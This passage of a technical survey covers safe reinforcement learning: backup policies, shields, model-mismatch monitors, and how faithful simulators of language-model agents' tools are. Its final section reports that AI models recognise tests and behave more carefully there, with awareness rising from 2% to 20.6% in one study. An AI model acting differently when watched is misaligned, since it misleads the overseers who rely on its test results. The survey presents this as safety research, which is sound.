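Engineers can't calculate an invariant set for most robots, so they look for a backup policy in other ways, often in a simulator. In 2022 Kai-Chieh Hsu and colleagues proposed a staged version called Sim-to-Lab-to-Real. In simulation, the robot learns a task policy and a backup policy trained only to avoid failure. In the laboratory, the backup policy overrides unsafe actions while the robot adapts to more demanding conditions. Before moving to real buildings, the researchers calculate a lower bound on how well and how safely the policies will perform in new places. The bound assumes that these places are statistically similar to the laboratory ones, so it doesn't cover kinds of buildings that the laboratory stage left out.

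The intermediate stage makes mistakes less serious, but the robot stops learning before it reaches the final setting. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present SOOPER, an algorithm that keeps learning on the real system. It starts from a cautious policy, trained on a small set of recorded data or in an imperfect simulator, and uses that policy as the backup. Methods that train with a margin for simulator error, such as SPiDR and RAMU, can provide this policy.

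SOOPER also needs a model with error margins. It trains several neural networks on the same data and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty *u*. From the model it calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected future cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the backup policy afterwards, with an extra charge of λ*u* at every step. The limit on the expected total cost is *d*. At step *t* the agent may take its own action if

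$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau} c_\tau \;+\; \gamma^{t}\, Q(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d$$

The agent decides whether to take an action by adding the discounted cost already incurred to the forecast cost and comparing the total with the limit. With a limit of 5, a cost so far of 2 and a forecast of 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the action goes ahead. If the forecast is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the backup policy acts.

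After each episode, SOOPER updates the model with the new data and trains the next policy in the updated model. A simulated run ends when the backup policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the backup when it has a better option. A bonus for visiting uncertain states directs the real runs to where data are most useful.

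Yarden As and colleagues published a related method, ActSafe, in 2025. Wendl and colleagues describe it as working in phases. The agent first explores without regard to reward, to learn the dynamics and expand the set of policies it can show to be safe. It then looks for a good policy in that set. ActSafe guarantees safety throughout and a nearly optimal policy at the end, but the agent may perform badly until then. SOOPER combines the phases, so the agent does useful work while it explores.

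#### What the guarantee assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER satisfies the cost limit in every episode with high probability. The theorem assumes that the true dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how quickly they change, and that random disturbances follow a normal distribution. The error margins must contain the true dynamics everywhere. The backup policy must meet the limit under every model that the engineers consider possible at the start, and from every state its cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This last condition is demanding because, if the best safe policy takes a bend at full speed, the backup policy must take over mid-bend and incur no more cost from there.

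The theorem also sets λ, which is about 5,900 with four state coordinates, a discount factor of 0.99, disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and an error margin of two standard deviations. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would add almost 600 to the forecast, when the limit is 5. For even the backup policy to pass the test, the uncertainty would have to be less than a ten-thousandth of the disturbances' standard deviation. A usable system needs a much smaller λ, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiments also use neural networks in place of the theory's model.

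The rule can also fail when outcomes are random, even if the model is exact. Suppose the limit is 5, the backup policy has zero cost, and the agent can take a shortcut whose cost is either 9 or 0 with equal probability. The expected cost is 4.5, so the rule allows the shortcut. If the cost is 9, the backup policy takes over. If it is 0, the rule allows a second shortcut of the same kind. Ignoring the discount, the expected total cost is 4.5 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, which is over the limit. It approaches 9 as the number of available shortcuts grows.

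The rule bounds the expected cost from each moment onward, but it doesn't count past risks that happened to turn out well. One remedy is to subtract the expected extra cost of each risky action from the budget whether or not the cost occurs. The first shortcut would then use 4.5 of the budget of 5, leaving too little for the second. The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the problem similarly by dividing the permitted risk among the possible outcomes in advance.

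SOOPER also comes with a promise about performance. The total reward lost over *N* episodes, compared with the best safe policy, is at most proportional to

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. The average loss per episode falls to zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of *N*, which is true for very smooth dynamics but not for rough ones. The argument relies on uncertainty shrinking along the route of the best policy. A robot that may never jump from the edge of the ditch collects no data there, so this can happen only if its permitted jumps are informative enough about the forbidden one.

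#### Results on simulated and real systems

Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies in simulators with altered physics, then continued learning in the original simulators, on five tasks that included navigation and a race car. They estimated each policy's cost from 128 runs. SOOPER's highest average cost during training stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in a task where the agent saw only camera images and in one where the backup policy was learned from two million recorded steps.

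Wendl and colleagues then ran the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The backup policy came from a simulator based on simple physics. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit after every round of learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the backup policy. This is direct evidence that an imperfect simulator can supply a useful starting policy. But the limit applies to average cost, so a single run may have hit a tire, and five repetitions would probably not reveal a rare failure. They leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

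### Learning the backup policy as well

In RECREG, also by Goodall and Belardinelli, the agent learns both a task policy and a backup policy. The backup policy only minimises the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the probability that a violation will ever follow if the agent takes that action and then uses the backup policy. The agent takes the action if this probability is below the current step's tolerance. The tolerances for all steps must add up to no more than the permitted risk for the run. Training assigns rejected actions a value of zero, so the task policy learns to stop proposing them.

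RECREG can also handle rules about the order of events. In Seaquest, one rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A single screen doesn't show how long ago the pickup was, so a small program counts the steps since then, and the shield treats the count as part of the state.

The guarantee depends on how much the engineers know. If they know every transition probability, they can calculate the safest possible backup policy in advance, and the agent is safe from its first step. If they don't, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes. Goodall and Belardinelli then require the one-step error to be at most

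$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{H}$$

for every action in every state. Here *H* is a horizon long enough to reveal any unsafe action, and ε′ is the part of the step's tolerance set aside for model error. In a third version the agent learns the violation probability directly, without a model.

The error tolerances become very small. Suppose a run has 500 steps and a permitted risk of 5%, divided equally among the steps, so each step has a tolerance of 0.0001. If half of that is for model error and the horizon is 30 steps, the one-step error must be below 0.0000017. In a grid with 100 cells, four actions and four possible outcomes per action, a standard bound for probabilities estimated from counts then requires trying each action in each cell about two trillion times.

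The visits also have to include the dangerous actions. To learn by counting that flying north from cell 4A often ends in a building, the drone has to fly north from there many times, which a working shield would prevent. The guarantee for the counting version therefore applies only after the agent has gathered data that safe exploration would not let it gather. The backup policy has the same problem, since the safety theorem needs it to meet the limit from every starting state, and a policy learned from scratch doesn't do so at first.

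Goodall and Belardinelli tested both learning versions on nine small simulated tasks, with ten runs each, and reported the share of the last 100 episodes that were safe. Five of the tasks required a safety probability of at least 99%.

| Task | Counting version | Version without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing, second map | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Colour-bomb grid, rule 1 | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Colour-bomb grid, rule 2 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
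| Colour-bomb grid, rule 3 | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Small Pacman | 98.4% | 89.4% |

Each version missed the requirement in four of the five tasks, although some shortfalls are within the margin of error. Both met the requirement in the four tasks where it was looser, at 95% or 96%. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the misses mainly to larger state spaces, which are harder to explore.

In Pacman, RECREG did best when it had a correct model. With known probabilities, it was safe in 99.7% of episodes and earned a reward of 0.995. The counting version was nearly as safe but earned only 0.063, so it avoided danger largely by giving up the task. The version without a model earned 0.912 and broke the rule in about one episode in ten. These figures exclude the early episodes, when the agent knew least.

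For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with a world model. On a navigation task with camera images, the violation rate was 0.005, compared with 0.056 for an unshielded agent, but the reward was 17.3 instead of 22.2. On a harder vehicle, the violation rate was 0.004 instead of 0.084, but the reward was less than half the unshielded agent's. These experiments used a tolerance of 0.01 for every step of a 1,000-step episode. The tolerances add up to 10, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee here and the evidence for the reductions is purely experimental.

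### When the backup policy is unsafe

All these methods rely on the backup policy in an emergency, and a backup policy trained in a faulty simulator inherits its faults. Suppose the delivery drone learned its backup policy, to climb above the roofs and hover, in the simulator that keeps the battery at full voltage. Late in a long flight, the shield will let the drone fly towards a building because it could climb clear in the simulator, even though the real battery is now too weak for that climb.

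Real data may not correct this. The drone may have climbed hundreds of times early in its flights, always successfully. If the model doesn't include the battery, it combines all these climbs and predicts the next one with a narrow error margin. SOOPER's theorem would not apply, because it assumes the engineers know a bound on the simulator's error that covers effects like this. Even if SOOPER's forecast turned pessimistic, it could only hand over to the same backup policy.

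Engineers therefore need to test the backup policy separately, in the states where it will take over. These differ from the states it visits when it runs from the start, because a fast task policy hands over at high speed or close to an obstacle. A good test deliberately triggers the handover far from any real hazard, with both a full and a nearly empty battery, and compares the recovery with the forecast. A run of 299 handovers without a failure supports a failure rate below 1%, but a tolerance of 0.00001 would need about 300,000, so the evidence for such a low rate must come almost entirely from the model.

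### When the error margins are too narrow

The forecasts are pessimistic only if the error margins are wide enough. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, just as SPiDR's simulators can agree when they all lack the same effect. Wendl and colleagues report that the spread of their networks' predictions was reliable in practice, but this may not hold for tasks other than those they tested.

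Good overall accuracy can hide failures far from the agent's earlier data. Suppose a model's margins should contain the true next state 99% of the time, and the engineers check them on 10,000 real steps. They find 100 misses, as expected. But if 60 of the misses fall within the 100 steps that took the agent furthest from its earlier data, the margins failed in 60% of the cases where the shield most depended on them. The engineers should therefore check those steps separately, using the predictions the model made before it learned from them.

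The shape of the distribution also matters at very small tolerances. The Gaussian-process shield treats the predicted states as normally distributed, and a check of most of the test environments roughly supported this. But a rough match is weak evidence about events with a probability of one in 100,000. Suppose 99% of disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% are gusts with a standard deviation of 5. The overall standard deviation is about 1.11. Normally distributed disturbances would exceed 4.26 times that value in a given direction once in 100,000 steps, but these disturbances would exceed it about once in 600.

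### When the dynamics are not smooth

An agent can extend what it knows to an untried action only if similar actions have similar results. Sudden changes break this assumption, such as a foot touching the ground, a tire starting to slide, or a floor changing from dry to wet. In these cases, the rate of change has no limit, or the limit is much higher than the engineers assumed.

In the cart example, the assumed limit was an increase of 4 metres in stopping distance for each extra metre per second. Suppose the wheels lock above 3.5 metres per second, so that the cart needs 11 metres to stop from a speed of 4. That trial passed the safety calculation because the cart had stopped in 6 metres from a speed of 3, but the cart now hits the wall. The earlier data showed an increase of only 2 metres for each metre per second, so an engineer who estimated the limit from them would have been even more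 confident that the trial was safe. Data can reveal that an assumed limit is too low, but a limit that fits all the data so far may still be too low for the next untried action.

The limit must therefore come from knowledge of the machine, such as the speed at which its tires lose grip. Without that knowledge, engineers can't rely on the forecast for the first trial at each new speed. They can run that trial against a foam wall and put the real wall back only after the cart has stopped short of the foam.

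## Detecting in operation that the model is wrong

A cart that has passed its trials against a foam wall can still hit a real wall months later, because brakes wear and floors get wet. *Position* (2026), a paper about reinforcement learning after deployment, points out that domain randomization and similar methods assume engineers can close the sim-to-real gap during training, although hardware keeps degrading afterward. Engineers therefore need a way to detect during operation that the real environment no longer matches the model behind the safety claim, and they need to decide in advance what the system will do when that happens.

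### Checking every transition

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) models a system with differential equations and uses a theorem prover to show that certain actions keep it safe. Software then derives two tests from the model. The first allows only actions that the proof covers. The second, called the model monitor, checks after each action whether the equations could have produced the change in state.

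Their simplest example is a car that either coasts or accelerates at a fixed rate *A*. If it accelerates for *t* seconds from speed *v* and position *p*, the monitor requires

$$v' = v + At, \qquad p' = p + vt + \tfrac{1}{2}At^2$$

If the car accelerates at *A* = 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second, it should travel 5.25 metres in half a second and reach 11 metres per second. If it coasts, it should travel 5 metres and stay at 10 metres per second. A measured speed of 10.6 fits neither case, so the monitor reports a mismatch. On a real car, the test needs a tolerance for sensor noise, and a tolerance wide enough to prevent false alarms will also hide small errors.

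As long as every transition fits the model, the agent chooses among the actions proved safe, and the safety guarantee holds. After a mismatch, the guarantee ends and the agent may take any action, because a proof about a wrong model no longer shows which actions are safe. The algorithm checks only the latest transition, so the agent goes back to relying on the model as soon as one transition fits again.

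Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another. At random moments, with 5% probability, they moved the cars two units closer together, which the model did not allow for. The learned policies crashed from 3 to 7 of about 12,800 starting states, depending on the length of training, while an ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,000. But the monitored car mostly avoided crashes by falling so far behind that it lost the car in front, which happened from more than 96% of the starting states.

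### Keeping several candidate models

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer start from several models, each with its own safety proof. At every step the agent discards the models that the last transition contradicts, then takes an action that is safe in all remaining models.

Suppose the cart's designers don't know whether the floor will be dry, wet or icy. Full braking slows the cart by 8, 5 or 2 metres per second squared in the three models. A cart with speed *v* and braking rate *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, so from 10 metres per second it needs 6.25, 10 or 25 metres. It may therefore travel at no more than 10 metres per second when it is 25 metres from a wall. Braking fully for half a second should reduce its speed by 4, 2.5 or 1 metres per second. If its speed falls by 2.5 metres per second, the agent discards the dry and icy models,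 and the speed limit at 25 metres rises to about 15.8 metres per second. Gentle braking would have slowed the cart equally on all three floors, so it would not have ruled out any model. One version of the algorithm therefore favours actions that distinguish between the remaining models, as long as those actions are safe in all of them.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. To produce the candidates, they use verification-preserving model updates, which change a model's equations, control rules and safety proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations, adjusts the control rules to allow for it and repairs the proof. Another turns a fixed obstacle into one that moves in a circle. Engineers would normally prepare these updates before operation, because the calculations take time. In a cruise-control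 test where an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204.

The theorem doesn't cover a floor that is missing from the list. If the cart loses only 0.5 metres per second on a patch of oil, the observation contradicts all three models. With no models left, the rule "take an action that is safe in every remaining model" permits every action. Engineers have to add a rule for an empty list, such as handing control to a backup policy.

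Discarded models can also become correct later. If the cart has ruled out ice and then rolls onto some at 15.8 metres per second, it needs 62.5 metres to stop, and it detects the ice only when it brakes. Fulton and Platzer restore the full list of models when the system starts a new subtask, for example when a car leaves a junction and approaches a pedestrian crossing. The cart would have to do the same whenever the floor might have changed.

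*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with ranges. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θ*u* + φ, where *u* is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield assumes the weakest braking that the ranges allow, which is the lowest θ times the maximum braking command, minus the highest φ. Suppose that command is 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.2, the shield assumes braking of 0.4 metres per second squared, so the train needs 500 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements then show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.1, the assumed braking rises to 0.8 and the stopping distance falls to 250 metres.

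These ranges only narrow, so if the brakes wear, the shield will keep using an estimate that is no longer true. Feng and colleagues handle a similar problem in another example, where the slope of the track varies, by loosening the bound on the slope as the train moves away from where it measured the slope. Engineers could similarly loosen a bound on the brakes over time if they knew how fast brakes can wear.

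### Shields that re-estimate their probabilities

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, built traffic-light shields that keep learning while they run. For each state and action, the program keeps a weight for every possible next state. After each observation, it multiplies these weights by a factor λ below 1, so that older observations count for less, and adds 1 to the weight of the state that occurred. The estimated probability of a next state is its weight divided by the total. Every 500 steps, the program builds a new abstract model from the estimates and calculates a new shield.

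When traffic in the simulation shifted heavily to one road, the fixed traffic-light controller let long queues build up, while the adaptive shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude. These shields were designed only to reduce waiting time, so the result shows that re-estimation can follow a change but not that it preserves safety.

Safety makes λ harder to choose. The total weight approaches 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.9 gives a memory of ten observations, and the 0.3 that Pranger and colleagues used in their main experiment gives fewer than two. A program with such a short memory reacts quickly to traffic but forgets a hazard that occurs once in 500 visits. A memory of 500 observations requires λ = 0.998, but the program then takes hundreds of observations to register a change.

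*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates an interval for each transition probability during training and recalculates the shield as the intervals narrow. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it can block so many actions that the agent never collects the data that would narrow the interval. A program that never discards old data can also miss a change in the environment altogether.

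The method assumes that the environment doesn't change. Suppose a gust hits the drone on 1% of 10,000 visits to a cell, and then construction next door raises the rate to 5%. After another 1,000 visits, the estimate from all 11,000 visits is about 1.4%. A 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality has an upper end of only 2.7%, so even the robust shield excludes the true rate of 5%.

### How long the first violation takes

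Suppose the model gives a violation probability of zero but the true rate is 0.002 per step, as with the drone's unmodelled motor failure. The first violation then occurs after 500 steps on average. Half the time it occurs within 347 steps, but in one case in twenty it takes more than 1,496, and a system that had run that long without a violation would look safe.

A single violation refutes a model that rules violations out, but a model that understates the risk is harder to refute. If the model predicts a violation rate of 0.001 per step and the true rate is 0.002, a sequential test with 5% error rates needs about 7,000 steps on average to detect the difference, and about 14 violations occur in that time.

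If one violation destroys the drone, a monitor that reacts only to violations can't protect it, but it can still protect the rest of a fleet. With ten identical drones in the air, the first crash comes after 50 steps on average, and the operator can then ground the other nine.

### Signs that come before a violation

Harmless prediction errors can warn of a hazard before it occurs if both have the same cause. Suppose a worn motor fails with probability 0.002 per step and also gives slightly less thrust, so the drone climbs less than the model predicts. Over one step, the shortfall is no larger than the usual random error, but it recurs, so averaging the errors over many steps can reveal it.

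A test called CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such evidence. Let *z* be the shortfall at each step, measured in standard deviations of the normal prediction error. The program keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. While the model is right, *z* averages zero and the total keeps falling back towards zero. If the climb falls short by one standard deviation on average, the total grows by about 0.5 per step. With a threshold of 10 and independent, normally distributed errors, the alarm comes after about 20 steps, and false alarms occur about once in 140,000 steps. The risk that the motor fails during those 20 steps is about 4%. Pranger and colleagues proposed CUSUM for noticing changes in traffic but didn't test it. It gives no warning of a motor that works perfectly until it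 fails.

CUSUM needs a variable and a direction to watch. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the model's whole prediction at every step. "Alignment" here means the match between model and system. One of the paper's measures, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. If the model gives a 0.9 chance that the drone will rise and 0.1 that it will not, the score is 0.02 if it rises and 1.62 if it doesn't. The monitor calculates a range that, with high probability, contains the expected average score at every step, so engineers can check it as often as they like without causing extra false alarms.

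Even a perfect model scores badly in an unpredictable environment, so a second version of the monitor compares the model with a reference model. Henzinger and colleagues tested it on eight small benchmark systems. When they inverted the model's probabilities, so that likely events became unlikely, the monitor rated the true model as better after an average of 29 to 52 observations. With mild random errors, it took 71 to 105 observations in five systems and was still inconclusive after 1,000 in the other three.

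Operators don't have the true model to compare with, but they can use a simple reference that treats all possible next states as equally likely. With that reference, the monitor still detected the inverted models within 33 to 54 observations, but it rated the mildly wrong model better than the reference in four of the eight systems. A better reference, such as an older model that engineers already trust, would make the comparison stricter.

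The monitor is also weak on rare events. If a motor fails with probability 0.002, a model that gives the failure zero probability has an expected Brier score of 0.004, while the true model scores 0.003992. No monitor could distinguish the two by average score in a reasonable time. Henzinger and colleagues therefore added a version that gives more weight to the transitions on which the safety result depends. In their example, the model wrongly implied that the system could never leave a group of safe states, and the weighted monitor detected the error earlier than the unweighted one. Both versions average over the whole run, so a hundred bad predictions after 10,000 good ones barely change the score. The monitor therefore needs regular restarts when late changes are expected.

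Two other recent designs produce data that could serve as a warning. The software in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) records what a factory's scheduling policy intended separately from what happened, which helps engineers distinguish a poor decision from a machine that failed to carry out a good one. *Real-is-Sim* (2025) describes a simulator that runs alongside a robot and continuously corrects the simulated state using real observations. These corrections keep the current state accurate but don't by themselves fix the physics used for forecasts. Engineers should log the size of the corrections, because an increase probably means the forecasts are getting worse.

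### Choosing a response

Stopping requires the least knowledge of what went wrong, but some systems are safe only while they move. A humanoid robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. Suppose the drone's alarm sounds over a lake, 50 steps from the shore, and the motor fails with probability 0.002 per step. Landing at once loses the drone, and hovering runs down the battery while the motor could still fail. Flying to the shore is the best of the three options, with a crash risk of about 9.5%.

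*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a monitor that learns to predict whether a robot can stop safely from its current state. The training runs start from states recorded on the real robot and then simulate the fallback controller, so the simulator's errors affect only the simulated attempt to stop. But if the alarm was raised because the simulator has the floor friction wrong, the same error may also make the stopping prediction wrong.

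Handing over to a backup policy suits systems that can't stop, provided that the policy doesn't rely on the part of the model that failed. After a mismatch, the agent in Fulton and Platzer's 2018 study instead learned to bring the car's behavior back towards what the model allowed, so that the proof would apply again. When the researchers disturbed the cars with 50% probability, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. With 5% probability, the number fell from 3 to 2, a difference too small to mean much.

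Tightening the limit keeps the system working and is reasonable when the model includes the hazard but has its size slightly wrong. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound that can set the margin. If a policy meets a cost limit *d* in training and the system estimates its real parameters from *N* real samples, the expected real cost is at most

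$$d + L\,\epsilon(N)$$

where ε(*N*) is the average error of the estimate and *L* limits how much the cost changes per unit of error. With *L* = 10 and an error of 0.1, a real limit of 5 requires a training limit of 4. This doesn't help with a missing hazard. A shield whose model contains no motor failure calculates the same zero risk from it under any limit.

Rebuilding the model addresses the cause but takes time and new data. Pranger and colleagues needed 0.06 to 15 seconds to calculate a shield on a desktop computer, depending on the model's size. That is fast enough for traffic lights, but a drone near a building can't wait 15 seconds. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) warns that such delays could be fatal and describes a method that prepares shields in advance for every safety requirement that might arise, such as avoiding a newly discovered obstacle.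 Engineers could similarly prepare shields for worn tires or a weak battery, although the method itself assumes that only the safety requirement changes.

The new model also needs its own error margins. Reed and Lahijanian (2024) note in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* that several earlier methods built a model from data and then guaranteed safety only in that model. Their shield uses probability intervals wide enough to cover the learning error, the random disturbances and the error from merging many real states into one. The method still requires a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be, and data from before the change would make its intervals unreliable.

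The rebuilt model must then be tested in real runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.002 per step takes about 1,500 steps without a violation. The drone should fly those steps over a net or low enough to survive a fall, because the evidence that it is safe won't exist until the test is complete.

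## Simulated environments for language-model agents

Software agents also need somewhere to practise where mistakes do no harm. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as writing text. To send an email, edit a file or click a link, the model writes a short request, called a tool call, to a piece of software and then reads the reply. Such an agent can do serious damage. If a company asks it to tidy up old user accounts, for example, it may delete one that owns the payroll files.

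For a language-model agent, the state is everything its tools can reach, such as files, databases and mailboxes, and losing the payroll files would be a safety violation. Developers use simulators to train agents and see how they behave before letting them act on real systems. Software has no friction or wind to model, but an exact simulator is still hard to build because the state is enormous, other people keep changing it, and many services run on unpublished code.

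### Ways to imitate software

The quickest way to simulate an agent's tools is to have another language model write their replies. In ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, GPT-4 received a tool's description and the agent's call, then wrote a reply that such a tool might give. Nobody had to build the tools, so ToolEmu could cover 311 of them in 144 test cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares ToolEmu's roughly 15 minutes of work with about eight hours for a real isolated environment.

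Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu detected could happen in reality. The safest agent failed 23.9% of the tests, so if the same share of its failures were realistic, its true failure rate would be about 16%. But the reviewers saw only the failures ToolEmu detected, so their judgments don't cover the dangers it missed.

Developers can instead write a small program for each tool that stores the state and updates it after every call. The tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) work this way and never contact a real service. Each scenario specifies in advance which tools are safe and which cross a boundary, so the test mostly finds dangers that its designers thought of. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of agents that pass work to one another, uses a simpler method in which every call gets a plausible reply and the run continues as if the call had succeeded. This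 shows whether an agent would attempt something harmful, but not whether the attempt would work or how the agent would respond to an error.

A replica runs real software, such as a database or a web shop, on invented data inside a container, a closed-off part of a computer. The software behaves as it does elsewhere, so the replica's errors come from its surroundings, such as a small, tidy set of files that no colleague is editing at the same time. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) notes that building a reliable environment of this kind usually takes substantial manual work. Only four of the 40 safety tests that Li and colleagues surveyed use containers, and one uses live systems.

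A learned model can also predict the result of a web action. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains a language model on recordings of real browsing. Given a text outline of the page and the agent's action, the model describes what will change and applies the change to the old page. An agent can use such predictions to look ahead, as a shield does. But the model predicts only visible changes. After a click on "buy", it may correctly predict a thank-you page but miss a forbidden charge to the company's card, because the charge happens on the shop's server, which the model doesn't represent.

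Many tests also need a user for the agent to talk to, often simulated by a language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) distinguishes errors in how simulated users behave from errors in scoring, where the automatic verdict differs from a person's. Both can affect safety. For example, if the simulated manager always names the accounts to delete but the real one writes "get rid of the old ones", the test never includes the instruction most likely to make the agent delete the wrong accounts.

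### How accurate the imitations are

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two simulators with Lark, a workplace program for messages, calendars and documents. A language model wrote the first from Lark's documentation alone. For the second, the researchers sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the live service from test accounts, and a language model wrote a program that reproduced the recorded behavior. They then restored the state that had preceded each of 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded, and repeated the call in both simulators.

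The simulator based on documentation agreed with Lark on whether the call succeeded in 29 of the 50 cases (58%), and the one based on recordings agreed in 47 (94%). Most of the first simulator's errors were of the more dangerous kind, in which the simulator rejects a call that Lark accepts. It rejected 13 of the 25 calls that Lark had accepted, while the second simulator made this error twice. If such a call shared a confidential document with the whole company, it would fail in the simulator and the test would record a safe run, but in Lark the document would be shared.

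Fifty calls are a small sample, so the better simulator's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Each comparison covered only one call. If 6% of calls disagree, independently of one another, a ten-call task has a 54% chance of finishing without a disagreement.

A simulated tool may give the right reply but store the wrong result. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a tool's source code, the exact current state and a call, and asked them to predict the reply and every change to the state. The researchers compared these predictions with the results of running the code. Every model predicted the state correctly in at least 99% of the 100 cases where nothing should change, but in the 300 cases where the call changed something, the models' accuracy was only 10% to 23%. When a call changed five items, no model exceeded 4%.

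The models' replies looked much better than the states they produced. GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply to 82% of the state-changing calls but the right state for only 21%. Liu and colleagues found that models often overlooked side effects. For example, a model simulating an account tool might report that it deleted an account but leave in place the payroll files that the deletion should have removed. The agent would see nothing wrong, and a check of the files would find no harm.

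This measure is stricter than a safety question requires because the whole state had to match, including timestamps that nobody could predict without running the code. The main comparison also used the models without extended reasoning. Even so, a small model that the researchers trained for the task reached only 45% over all 400 cases, compared with 42% for the best of the seven models. When a safety constraint depends on the stored state, developers have good reason to maintain that state with ordinary code and use language models only for text such as emails.

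Learned models of text environments are more accurate when the environment is regular. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state in SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, with 57% accuracy, and with 73% after seeing three examples. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, models given a few examples reached only the mid-50s. Smaller models trained on recorded steps reached 98% in SciWorld, but even at that rate, the chance of at least one error in 20 steps is about one in three. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models of computer use also recognised the next state well but rapidly got worse over whole procedures, and proposed giving them relevant tutorials.

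Li and colleagues conclude that measured rates of unsafe behavior are higher in more realistic tests. They cite OpenAgentSafety, in which agents using a real browser and command line in containers behave unsafely in 50% to 86% of the vulnerable tasks, and compare this with ToolEmu's 23.9%. The comparison is weak evidence, because the tasks and agents differed and 23.9% was the rate of the safest agent. A sound comparison would test the same agent on the same tasks at both levels of realism, as the model-car studies did.

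They also ran twelve models through four safety tests and found no agreement between the rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model in a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, but the safest in a test of whether they obey malicious instructions hidden in their data. The four tests measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is unfaithful, but a good result on one is a poor guide to results on the others.

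### When the agent recognises the test

Unlike a simulated drone, a language model may behave differently when its surroundings aren't real, because it has read a lot about AI testing and its policy depends on everything in its input. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or an obvious opportunity to misbehave can reveal that the situation is a test. If the model then behaves more carefully than it would in real use, the simulation misrepresents its policy, and the measured violation rate will be too low even if every simulated tool replies exactly as the real one would.

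In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported that a model showed awareness of being tested more often as training went on, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6%. These figures count only awareness that appears in the model's written reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduces covert misbehavior, which makes tests misleading.

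Suppose an agent commits a violation in 5% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 4.9%, and if it recognises 20.6%, the rate is about 4.0%. At 90%, the measured rate would be 0.5%, an apparent tenfold improvement with no change in how the agent behaves in real tasks. As with other simulator errors, more test runs don't help, and developers who choose the version with the lowest measured rate may be choosing the one that recognises tests best.

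Developers can try to measure how recognisable a test is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) measures this with the realism win rate, for which the tested model is asked to tell test transcripts from real ones. This can reveal awareness that never appears in the model's reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model behaves differently as a result, so developers also need to compare its behaviour in tests it can identify with its behaviour in tests it can't.

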